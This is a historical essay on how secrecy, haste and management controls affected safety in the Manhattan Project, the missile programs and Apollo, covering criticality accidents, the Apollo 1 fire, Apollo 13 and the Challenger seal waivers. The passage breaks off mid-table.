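Safeguards against a familiar hazard could work well even if workers didn't understand isotope separation. Maintenance workers at Y-12 had to enter tanks containing high-voltage parts, and the latest tanks had five guards against electrocution. The worker could telephone the control room to have the current cut. A switch on the tank locked in the off position, and its key was needed to open the doors. Opening the doors cut the current automatically. Finally, the worker used a grounding hook to drain any remaining charge.

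Criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, was harder to handle this way. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal goes critical at about 46 kilograms, according to modern calculations in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021). Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so less than a kilogram dissolved in water can be enough. Officers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not how little could go critical in water. A storage rule based on the bomb figure could have allowed a lethal accident.

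The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, and Los Alamos then sent Richard Feynman, a young theorist. Feynman recalled telling the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff learned how the material behaved, and he said they then let him explain it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped engineers calculate safe storage procedures. Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events decades later, so he may have embellished the dialogue. Still, secrecy clearly raised the risk of an accident here, and an outsider who knew the physics corrected the problem before anyone died.

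Secrecy also slowed the project's scientific work. In his memoir *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes going from group to group in Chicago to learn about each one's problems. He suggested a different method to one group, which then solved in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months.

### The Philadelphia explosion

In June 1944 Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build S-50, another uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. It would use thermal diffusion, a Navy method that separates isotopes between hot and cold surfaces. In late August ten soldiers volunteered for related work at the Navy's pilot plant in Philadelphia. They knew only that the job was dangerous, that the process was untried and that it would help win the war, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013).

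On September 2, two chemists, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, were trying to clear a clogged tube when a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded and broke nearby steam pipes. The gas reacted with the steam to form hydrofluoric acid, which fatally burned both men and injured three soldiers. The explosion also sent a cloud of the uranium compound over much of the Navy Yard, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr*. S-50 began operating two weeks later.

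Haste probably contributed, since the soldiers were working with an untried process while their plant was still under construction. But a clogged tube can also cause an accident in a laboratory that isn't rushed, and a rule requiring competitive bids would not have prevented the clog. A review by engineers familiar with uranium hexafluoride might have helped. The Army's enrichment program had such engineers, but the Navy had worked in isolation from the Army's project and in competition with it. That isolation also contributed to the rush, because Los Alamos learned only in 1944 how useful the Navy's method could be.

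The benefit of the rush is uncertain. The Y-12 National Security Complex credits S-50 with shortening the war by about three weeks, while Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* gives an estimate that the plant sped up uranium production for the Hiroshima bomb by one week. With thousands of soldiers dying every day, even a week could outweigh two deaths on numbers alone, but only if the bomb ended the war sooner, which historians still dispute.

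The Navy Yard does not appear in the District's table of sites, so the official total of 62 may leave out Bragg and Meigs. Their families had little chance to press for an explanation while the work was secret. The Navy honored Bragg only in 1993, after his brother and one of the injured soldiers campaigned for it.

### Two deaths after the war

Los Alamos had four criticality accidents in 1945 and 1946. The first two injured nobody seriously. In February 1945 an experiment called Dragon, designed to go briefly beyond critical, released far more energy than expected and blistered its uranium blocks. In June physicists put 35 kilograms of enriched uranium in a plastic box, lowered it into a tank, and began filling the tank with water. The box leaked, water reached the uranium, and a chain reaction started, even though Los Alamos had taught Oak Ridge about the danger of water.

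The other two accidents were fatal. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere to reflect neutrons back into the metal. One brick slipped from his hand onto the assembly, which went critical at once. He pushed the brick away but had already received a lethal dose, and he died the following month. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating criticality with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold two beryllium half-shells apart. The screwdriver slipped, the upper shell dropped, and Slotin died nine days later.

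*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* warns against dismissing all four accidents as sloppy work. It cites the immense pressure of 1945, when troops were dying every day, and the difficulty of calculating criticality for such complicated shapes. That defense fits the first two accidents much better than the fatal ones. Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's demonstration came nine months later.

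Safer methods already existed. Around the start of 1945, other Los Alamos physicists had used machines that raised part of an assembly into place and automatically shut down the reaction if the neutron count passed a set limit. People still stood in the room, though, and they stacked some experiments by hand.

Wartime habits probably explain more than deadlines do. Slotin had shown an unusual tolerance for risk before he reached Los Alamos. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) reports that at Oak Ridge he decided on his own to swim in a reactor pool and make repairs underwater so that experiments could resume on Monday. He also helped load Oak Ridge's Graphite Reactor in November 1943. Its directors had ordered the crew not to let it go critical before the directors arrived in the morning. The reactor needed less uranium than the crew had expected,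 so Slotin was knocking on the directors' doors at 4 a.m., according to Snell and Weinberg's *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (1964). Nobody was hurt, and Los Alamos later put him in charge of its critical assemblies.

After Slotin's death Los Alamos moved this work to a separate site and wrote new rules:

- Staff had to run experiments remotely unless only several independent and improbable accidents together could make the assembly critical.
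- They had to monitor neutrons and bring the parts together slowly enough for a person to react.
- They had to predict the critical point from measurements taken safely below it.
- Each assembly needed two independent devices that could stop the chain reaction.
- Staff had to follow written procedures.

Only one other criticality experiment in the United States has killed anyone since. Two deaths within a year are a small baseline, and safety might have improved anyway after the war. But the rule on remote operation clearly makes a slip much less dangerous, because the operator is not standing beside the plutonium. This is strong evidence that friction can improve safety when it is designed to prevent a particular accident. Remote operation slowed each experiment, but the two fatal experiments had no wartime deadline to meet.

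### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The project's most consequential safety review examined whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere and endanger everyone on Earth. The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. He suggested that the bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion released enough heat, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

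J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled that they decided more experiments were necessary (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. In a 1991 interview quoted on a physics forum, Bethe said that Teller had also given the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations resolved it.

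Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A fusion reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it away as X-rays, to which the surrounding air is largely transparent. The report therefore compared two rates at each temperature:

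safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production.

A factor above 1 means the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that nuclei reacted whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each reaction released as much energy as possible. The factor stayed above 1, though it fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

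No bomb of the time could heat enough air to that temperature. According to the report, the smallest ball of air that could hold in enough of the reaction's energy was about 57 meters in radius. Heating it would have taken the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and only about a fifth of that fissioned.

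Compton's later account was much less reassuring. In a published interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one.

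Wiescher and Langanke stress that without measured reaction rates, nobody could call ignition strictly impossible in 1945. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the rates only in the 1950s and found them lower than LA-602 had assumed. The missing data were a smaller danger than an effect nobody had thought of, because the pessimistic assumptions already allowed for much of the uncertainty. LA-602 acknowledged that a more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility and called for further work.

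Everyone known to have checked the calculation belonged to the project. They were superb physicists, but they shared much of the same training and information, so they could all have missed the same error. American weapons designers did in 1954, when they assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing to the explosion in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists of 1945 were right about the atmosphere, but that does not show that an internal review was an adequate safeguard when an error could have killed everyone.

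An outsider could raise the question only after the war. Before the Navy's 1946 bomb tests at sea, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether an underwater explosion might ignite the water. He admitted that nuclear physics was not his field, but he thought the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

### People with no one to ask for them

Secrecy removed several outside checks on ordinary workplace safety. In most cases the District refused to let in state labor inspectors and the companies that insured workers against injury. It sent them assurances instead and had its own staff do the inspections. Judging by the injury rates, this seems to have worked for falls, burns and electric shocks. These accidents were easy to see, and the Army had a reason to prevent them because injuries delayed work on the bomb.

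The Manhattan Project had less reason to worry about the public. Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, and this released radioactive iodine through tall stacks. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so waiting another 24 days to dissolve the fuel would have removed seven-eighths of the iodine. Operators were unwilling to wait because of the wartime demand for plutonium. A later federal study estimated that Hanford released more than half a million curies of iodine-131 in 1945 alone; the Three Mile Island accident released roughly 15 curies.

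Residents downwind learned about this only in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of old records. The health effects are uncertain. Children who drank milk from local cows probably received the largest doses, but a large study of people who had grown up nearby found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses.

The first bomb test, code-named Trinity, dropped fallout on New Mexico ranches and towns on July 16, 1945. The Army had prepared for a possible evacuation, but it didn't evacuate anyone or warn them beforehand. Five days later Warren advised Groves that any future test of this size should be at least 150 miles from people. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. If they are right, Trinity harmed more people than all the fatal workplace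 accidents in the District's record.

A county health officer with access to Hanford's plans could have asked how long the fuel would be left to cool. A local newspaper could have told ranchers to keep their children indoors and throw away the milk. These steps would have revealed that something dangerous was happening, but wouldn't have required anyone to reveal how a bomb worked. Outside oversight could therefore have reduced the harm with some loss of secrecy, and the Army never had to justify choosing secrecy to the people affected.

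None of the deaths can be tied to the project's freedom from bidding and open budgets. DuPont's practices and the District's safety rules probably saved workers' lives, and written rules for critical experiments might have saved Daghlian and Slotin. Secrecy increased the danger most. It kept knowledge from people who handled uranium and left Hanford's neighbors and the New Mexico ranchers with nobody to represent them.

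## Did management controls make Apollo safer?

In 1954 the Air Force began a crash program to build an intercontinental missile, modeled partly on the Manhattan Project. The early missiles failed so often that engineers developed stricter management methods, which officials who had worked on the missiles brought to NASA in 1963. In *The Secret of Apollo*, the historian Stephen Johnson argues that this "bureaucracy for innovation" made unreliable rockets dependable and cost less than continued failure would have.

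Johnson's argument starts from the nature of rockets. An unstable flame can destroy an engine in well under a second, too fast for a pilot to react. A missile flies only once, so nobody can land it and inspect it for faults. Many faults also arise where two parts meet, and no single specialist is responsible for both. Engineers therefore had to find mistakes before launch, through inspections, tests and records. The military gave its quality inspectors a separate reporting channel so that contractors and program officials could not pressure them.

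### Missiles with fewer approvals

*The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002) reports that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile program, at first needed 38 approvals or concurrences to build test facilities. Schriever and a sympathetic official, Trevor Gardner, set up a committee to simplify the process. Schriever later admitted that they had filled it with people "who would come up with the right answers". The resulting Gillette Procedures, which the secretary of defense approved in November 1955, let Schriever submit one plan a year to a single Defense Department committee. FAS's *The 6555th*, a history of an Air Force test unit, gives a different count, with levels of review falling from 42 to 10. The time to issue a contract for an industrial facility fell from 251 days to 43 by 1958.

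Schriever also had contractors design, test and manufacture the missiles at the same time, while the Air Force built the bases. He called this concurrency. It saved years, but a late change to one part could require rebuilding factory tools and launch sites.

Five of the first eight Atlas missiles failed in flight, and the next two series did about as badly. Reliability rose to 68 percent with Atlas D, the first version built for combat. In 1960 an Atlas and a Titan, the backup missile, exploded while crews were loading propellant, and each wrecked its test facilities in California. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 percent reliable, but Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, put the true figure at 56 percent.

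In his foreword to Johnson's 2002 book, the Air Force historian Richard Hallion writes that bypassing red tape also eliminated necessary checks and so led to test failures. This is less convincing for many of the approvals that Gillette's committee cut, because they concerned budgets and buildings, and another signature on a construction contract would not have exposed a faulty relay. But Schriever's group also neglected its technical records. Engineers from Ramo-Wooldridge, which supervised the contractors' technical work, often persuaded contractors to change a design without issuing a written directive. Launch crews and contractors modified missiles on the pad without recording the changes. Some missiles then failed in tests because they no longer matched their drawings.

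The remedy was configuration control, which meant that no one could change a design until a board representing all the affected groups had approved the change, and that records had to connect each drawing to the actual hardware. The Air Force adapted the idea from Boeing's aircraft work and introduced it in late 1959 on Minuteman, a new solid-fuel missile. Atlas got its own board in 1960. Colonel Samuel Phillips, who managed Minuteman, saw that the boards could also control spending if every proposal had to include its cost and effect on the schedule.

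Minuteman came in on time and within budget. Atlas, Titan and Thor, another early missile, became satellite launchers and were more than 90 percent reliable from the mid-1960s on. But the timing doesn't show that configuration control was responsible. Atlas D had been flying for more than a year before Atlas got its change board, so testing and experience must account for much of the early improvement. Of the 13 failures in the Atlas D series, five came from random faults in parts, four from personnel errors, two from engine problems and two from design flaws. Better parts and training would probably have prevented more of these than a change board. Minuteman also had an easier task in one respect, because solid fuel needs no pumps and cannot leak.

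Engineers would have learned something from every explosion under any system of management. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found that the average failure rate of several kinds of machine fell by roughly a quarter each time their total running time doubled. To achieve this, engineers had to find out why each machine failed and correct the fault in all the others, which is very hard if nobody knows how the failed machine differed from its drawings. Configuration control probably made this learning faster, and the effects of learning and configuration control cannot be separated cleanly.

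Outside oversight also contributed. After the explosions, a Defense Department investigation and Senate subcommittee hearings pressed the Air Force to make its missiles work. Schriever had escaped most of the people who could delay him, but he could still be questioned about the failures. Air Force / Space Digest (1964) was more favorable, calling the success of concurrency probably the missile program's foremost accomplishment. Even so, it credited the procedures that engineers developed for handling design changes.

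### Ranger's six failures

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had a similar experience with Ranger, a series of robot spacecraft meant to photograph the Moon before crashing into it. The first five missions, in 1961 and 1962, failed. Rocket faults stranded Rangers 1 and 2 in low orbits around Earth. Ranger 3 missed the Moon, and Johnson thinks a floating metal particle probably shorted two of its wires. Ranger 4 had stopped working before it hit the Moon. Ranger 5 lost power and flew past the Moon.

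A NASA board then investigated and criticized JPL for weak project management and too little testing. JPL replaced the project manager, froze the design earlier, tightened its control of changes and required engineers to account for each test failure. It stopped sterilizing spacecraft with heat, which may have damaged their electronics, and removed scientific instruments that drew attention away from the cameras. JPL launched nothing in the series for 15 months.

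Ranger 6 flew accurately to the Moon in February 1964 and sent back no pictures. According to Johnson, burning propellant outside the rocket had shorted exposed pins on a connector during launch, and the damage became apparent only three days later. More inquiries followed, including one by Congress, and JPL modified the camera circuits. Ranger 7 returned more than 4,300 photographs that July, and Rangers 8 and 9 also succeeded.

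Excluding two missions lost to rocket failures, JPL's spacecraft failed on all three missions before the reforms and on one of four afterwards. If the reforms had made no difference and the four failures had fallen at random among the seven missions, there would have been about an 11 percent chance (4/35) that the first three all failed. This suggests that the reforms helped, but JPL changed so many things at once that nobody can say which changes mattered. Mariner 2, which used much of Ranger's design, also flew successfully past Venus in December 1962, before the reforms could have affected it.

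According to a summary of Johnson's book in NASA's magazine ASK, JPL learned from Ranger and its successor Surveyor that it needed stronger project management, better change control and progressive design freezes. Ranger 6 also shows a limit of these controls. The fault lay in a connection between the rocket and its ground equipment, which a review of the spacecraft alone could easily have missed.

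### Europe's rocket

In the 1960s several European governments formed the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a satellite launcher called Europa. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. ELDO's central staff had to make the stages work together, but could not award contracts or direct the engineers, and the member governments tried to keep technical data to themselves.

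Britain's stage worked well on its own. Every flight that combined several working stages failed, and Johnson attributes all but one of those failures to faults where the parts met. When German and Italian engineers first tried to join their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters. On one flight, the electrical systems of the British and French stages interfered with each other during separation. The fourth failure in a row came on July 3, 1969, less than three weeks before the Moon landing. European leaders eventually dissolved the organization.

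ELDO had a bureaucracy in which seven governments negotiated over its work, and they had recognized the problem with connections within a year of its founding. But no one at ELDO could order two contractors to use the same ring.

Johnson contrasts ELDO with its sister organization, the European Space Research Organisation, which borrowed NASA's methods and built successful satellites. Europe's next launcher, Ariane, is a fairer comparison because, like ELDO's project, it was a large rocket rather than a satellite. The French space agency managed the whole project, with the authority over contractors that ELDO had lacked, and the first flight succeeded in 1979. European engineers had another decade of experience by then, so authority was not the only difference. But inexperience can hardly explain a fault as simple as a mismatched ring.

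### How a change got into Apollo

In Apollo's early years, panels of engineers from different NASA centers worked out how their equipment should fit together. NASA considered having General Electric coordinate the work, but the centers resisted. The company kept a narrower job that included assessing reliability, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration*.

George Mueller took over human spaceflight in September 1963. He came from Space Technology Laboratories, the successor to Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division. NASA's *The Apollo Spacecraft* (2023) records that in December he brought in Phillips, by then a general, who soon became Apollo program director. In May 1964 Phillips issued a configuration control manual that followed Air Force procedures.

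Suppose an engineer wanted to raise the voltage of a unit in the command module, the cabin in which the astronauts lived, from 5 volts to 7. The change would go through roughly these steps:

1. The engineer described the change and estimated its cost and its effect on the schedule. A proposal without estimates went no further.
2. Engineers responsible for other equipment on the same power supply worked out what they would have to alter.
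3. A control board at the Houston center, which managed the spacecraft, approved or rejected the proposal.
4. If the change affected another center's equipment, such as the launch tower in Florida, a joint panel recommended a solution. Each center's board then had to issue its own numbered directive, and both numbers went on the shared document.
5. NASA amended the contract, the factory altered the hardware, and inspectors checked that it matched the new drawing.

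Changes to the program's overall requirements went to Phillips in Washington. A later edition of NASA's *Apollo Program Configuration Management Manual* has separate sections on audits and on verifying that major changes had reached the hardware.

This process is good at catching a change whose side effects the engineer has not noticed. Missing such side effects was ELDO's great weakness, and separate reviews of the legs and the software missed the same kind of fault on *Mars Polar Lander*. But a control board considers proposed changes, so a danger in the original design may never come up at a meeting if nobody proposes changing it. The process also makes every change harder, including one that would remove a hazard.

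Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers in Alabama relied more on inspecting the hardware. When North American Aviation delivered second stages for the Saturn V Moon rocket, the engineers took each one apart and examined every piece. This nearly halted production, and NASA's administrator, James Webb, told them to stop because "We've got to trust American industry". One of the engineers then held up a rag and told Webb they were finding this inside the stages. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, Webb and the engineers settled on spending 10 percent of NASA's funding on in-house expertise, partly to check contractors' work.

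Von Braun also had engineers two levels below him write a page of notes every week, which he commented on and copied to everyone. Lichtgarn points out in a review of *The Secret of Apollo* that the managers in between could not edit the bad news. Both practices were older than Mueller's reforms or owed little to them, and NASA's *The Saturn Management Concept* traces the rocket's management back through von Braun's Army work to wartime Germany. Saturn's good record is therefore only partly evidence for the Air Force's methods.

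### Testing the whole rocket at once

Mueller added paperwork, but he also cut many test flights. In September 1963 two NASA officials told him that the first landing might slip to late 1971 (*What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?*, 2015), well past Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade. NASA had planned to fly each new stage under dummy upper stages before adding the next. On October 31, in the memo *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told the centers to fly the complete rocket and spacecraft from the beginning. Two or three flights without a crew would replace the gradual sequence. NASA also canceled the last six of 16 smaller Saturn I rockets, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*.

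Von Braun recalled in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that this "all-up" testing had "an unrealistic ring" to his team. They had learned to make no more than one major change between flights, because a failure after several changes could be hard to explain.

All-up testing makes more sense the more reliable the stages already are. A stage gets tested in flight only if the ones below it work. If each stage works 90 percent of the time, the third gets its test on 81 percent of flights (0.9²), so flying dummy stages first mostly wastes rockets. If each works half the time, as the early missiles did, the third gets its test on only 25 percent of flights. Mueller replaced slow, expensive checks in flight with cheaper ones on the ground. He made the centers expand their ground testing, which raised the odds that each stage would work in the air.

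The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly on November 9, 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, two of its second-stage engines shut down early, and its third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced the problems and tested the repairs on the ground, and the next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon that December. The rocket launched ten crews without killing anyone. Ten flights are too few to show that it was very safe, but nothing in them suggests that dropping the gradual tests made it dangerous. Von Braun later concluded that NASA could not have landed in 1969 without all-up testing.

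### The Apollo 1 fire

Apollo's first fatal accident happened on the ground, during a test on January 27, 1967. Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were in a spacecraft on an unfueled rocket at Cape Kennedy, rehearsing the countdown for what would have been the first crewed flight and checking whether the spacecraft could run on its own power. Technicians had sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. The cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air, and materials that merely smolder in air can burn fiercely in those conditions.

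At 6:31 p.m. one of the astronauts reported a fire. About 15 seconds later, rising pressure burst the cabin. The inner hatch opened inward, so the pressure had pinned it shut. Even under ideal conditions, the crew would have needed at least a minute to get out. Technicians working through smoke took about five minutes to open the hatches. By then all three astronauts had died from inhaling toxic gases.

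Phillips had already led a team in late 1965 to investigate the contractor, North American Aviation, which built the command module and the Saturn's second stage. That December he sent its president, Lee Atwood, a severe letter, with notes describing late deliveries, rising costs, poor workmanship and hardware shipped with much of the work unfinished. By late 1966 NASA thought the company had improved. Congress learned of the review only after the fire, when Senator Walter Mondale asked Webb about it at a hearing and Webb did not recognize it.

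The Phillips review gave good reason to distrust North American's workmanship, but did not warn about a fire in pure oxygen. North American had proposed a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, but NASA overruled it in 1962 because pure oxygen made the spacecraft lighter and simpler. In orbit the pressure would be only about 5 pounds per square inch, so a fire would spread less easily than in the ground test, which used more than three times that pressure.

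Others saw the danger. At a review in August 1966 the astronauts complained about the flammable netting and Velcro in the cabin, and Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft program, told his staff to have North American remove it, but plenty was still there the following January. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, a General Electric executive, wrote to Shea that NASA should not take too much comfort from its earlier flights with pure oxygen. Shea replied that NASA thought it could prevent a fire but would have a problem if one started. General Electric's job included assessing Apollo's reliability, but it had no power to stop a test.

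NASA appointed a review board under Floyd Thompson, the director of its Langley research center, and most of the members worked for NASA. The board reported in April 1967. It could not identify the ignition source with certainty, but thought an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin was most likely. It blamed the disaster on six conditions:

- a sealed cabin full of pressurized oxygen;
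- combustible material spread through much of the cabin;
- vulnerable wiring that carried the spacecraft's power;
- vulnerable pipes containing a corrosive, combustible coolant;
- inadequate means for the crew to escape;
- inadequate plans for rescue or medical help.

Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel or explosives, the usual reasons for doing so. As a result, no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by at the spacecraft.

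The investigation board reported that problems in program management, and in relations among the centers and the contractor, had sometimes led to an inadequate response to changing requirements. Lichtgarn is therefore too generous in writing that the investigators found no flaw in the way Mueller and Phillips had organized management. The spacecraft had left the factory with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out. Engineers issued another 623 after delivery, and 22 of those were missing from the configuration records on the day of the fire. The list of items to settle before the test lacked its required signatures because the people in charge had agreed orally to go ahead. NASA and North American also had different specifications for where flammable materials could go. Configuration control was meant to prevent this sort of mismatch, and Phillips's manual had been in force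 for more than two and a half years.

### Twenty months without a crew

NASA did not fly astronauts again until Apollo 7 on October 11, 1968, more than twenty months after the fire. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outward within seconds. Astronauts had already asked for an outward-opening hatch, and NASA had planned one for the next version of the spacecraft, mainly to make spacewalks easier. The cabin now held 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen on the launch pad. Engineers replaced most of the nylon with fireproof fabric, protected the wiring and strengthened the oxygen pipes. They also set fires in a full-scale model of the cabin to see whether the flames would spread.

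George Low, who succeeded Shea, set up a stricter control board for the spacecraft and chaired it himself. Low later recalled that the board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. It therefore rejected about a fifth of them during a major redesign of the spacecraft. Congress added outside oversight by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still reports on NASA's safety.

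No Apollo crew died after the fire, though an explosion on Apollo 13 nearly killed three astronauts. The redesign probably did more than the new board to prevent another cabin fire, because less flammable material, less oxygen on the pad and a better hatch reduced the danger even if a reviewer made a mistake. But the board helped NASA make hundreds of changes in two years without losing track of them, and a hurried redesign could easily have introduced new hazards.

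### Would more friction have prevented the fire?

Another approval from the same group of managers would probably not have prevented the fire. They all overlooked the same danger because 16 crewed Mercury and Gemini flights had used pure oxygen without a fire. Like the shuttle's early successes, that record was weak evidence: even if each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of fire, there would be a 44 percent chance of no fires in 16 flights. A further delay would not have helped either unless someone used it to examine the cabin, because the Velcro would have remained flammable.

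Classifying the test as hazardous would have put firefighters nearby, but they would still have had to open the same hatch. The astronauts probably lost consciousness within about half a minute of their suits failing. The classification could have saved them only if it had prompted someone to ask beforehand what might burn and how the crew would get out.

Enforcing the existing rules would have been more likely to help. If inspectors had checked that Shea's instruction about flammable materials was followed, and if NASA and North American had been working from the same specification, there would have been less to burn. This might have slowed the fire enough to change the outcome, although the oxygen and the hatch would still have been hazards.

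The most promising additional step was a burn test, in which engineers furnish a model cabin as it would be on the pad, fill it with oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch and light a spark. Before the accident NASA had mostly tested materials at the lower pressure of space. Shea would have found a fire in the model harder to dismiss than Paige's letter, which he could answer with his own judgment. Someone outside his chain of command would also have had to control the requirement, because a manager facing a launch date could otherwise have waived it. Building the model and fixing the problems it exposed would probably have delayed the first flight by months, but the fire delayed it by twenty months.

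## Why did NASA's reviews miss the faults behind Apollo 13, Challenger and Columbia?

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA looked for other places in the spacecraft where pure oxygen could feed a fire. It examined the high-pressure oxygen system in the service module, which sat behind the crew cabin and carried the main engine and most of the supplies, but overlooked the danger in the oxygen tanks. On April 13, 1970, one of those tanks caught fire inside and burst while Apollo 13 was on its way to the Moon. The tank had passed years of reviews, and so had the shuttle hardware involved in the later Challenger and Columbia accidents. These three cases are the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks layers of approval keep a program safe.

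### A switch rated for 30 volts

Each oxygen tank had an electric heater, with two thermostatic switches to cut the current at about 80°F. In 1962 North American, which built the spacecraft, told the tank's manufacturer, Beech Aircraft, to design for the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. In 1965 North American raised the specification to 65 volts for work on the ground, so that launch crews could pressurize the tank faster. A heater gives off about five times as much heat at 65 volts as at 28 (65² ÷ 28² ≈ 5.4). Beech never changed its order for the switches, which were rated for 30 volts. They could carry the higher voltage while closed, but if they started to open, an arc would weld them shut.

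Configuration control exists to catch this kind of mismatch, and Apollo had change boards by 1965. But according to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*, NASA, North American and Beech all reviewed the documents without noticing the problem. Testing didn't expose it either. Beech opened and closed the switches in an oven, but nobody required a test at 65 volts. Ordinary use didn't reveal the problem because the tank was fairly full and the cold oxygen kept the switches closed.

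Workers at North American's factory then left one bolt in place when they lifted out the shelf that held the tank, and the shelf fell about five centimeters, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Engineers concluded that the tank was undamaged and retested it, but they didn't fill it with liquid oxygen. The jolt had probably shifted a loose fill tube.

In March 1970, after a practice countdown, the launch crew could not empty the tank in the normal way, so they ran the heater for about eight hours to drive the oxygen out. They made this change through the change control system, telephoned the appropriate people at Houston, North American and Beech, and kept within the written limits, which allowed 65 to 85 volts for any length of time. Nobody told the officials dealing with the problem about the fallen shelf. As the tank warmed, the switches began to open and welded shut. Parts of the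 heater probably reached about 1,000°F, which ruined the Teflon insulation on nearby wires. A temperature reading went off the scale, and an ammeter on the control panel would have shown that the heater never switched off, but no one realized that it had stayed on.

Nearly 56 hours into the flight, the damaged wiring short-circuited and started the fire. The three astronauts survived by using the lunar lander as a lifeboat.

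The Apollo 13 Review Board found that staff had apparently followed the management controls of the time. More diligent staff at the launch site might have caught the fault by checking the ammeter. Another review of the procedure probably would not have caught it, because the reviewers would have compared the procedure with limits that already contained the mistake. A single test of a switch opening at 65 volts would have exposed the fault. When engineers ran such tests after the flight, the switch contacts welded shut.

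### Who knew about Challenger's seals

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah under the supervision of the Marshall Space Flight Center, NASA's rocket center in Alabama.

In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found no reply to either memo.

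In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The program's rules required a backup for such parts, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks signed one for NASA headquarters in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. He recalled that people thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Glynn Lunney, the program manager in Houston, had approved the waiver believing that the backup would work most of the time. Problem reports continued to list the joint as having a backup until after the accident.

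One safety check increased the danger. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to see whether they leaked. NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 pounds per square inch to 200, so that the surrounding putty could not hide a bad seal. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty, which protected the rings from hot gas. In the boosters' nozzle joints, the share of flights with damaged or leaking rings rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as the pressure increased. Engineers knew that the test could make holes, but they wanted proof that the rings would seal.

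On a flight in April 1985, the main ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and hot gas eroded the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which should have blocked further flights until engineers had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. NASA's rules required him to report the constraint to managers at the level above him, but they did not know it existed.

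Before each launch, the flight readiness review moved up through four levels. By January 1986 they knew very different things about the seals:

| Level | Reviewer | Knowledge of the seals |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol | Full history of damage, and its engineers' warnings about cold |
| III | Marshall's booster managers | Much of the same history, plus the launch constraint and its waivers |
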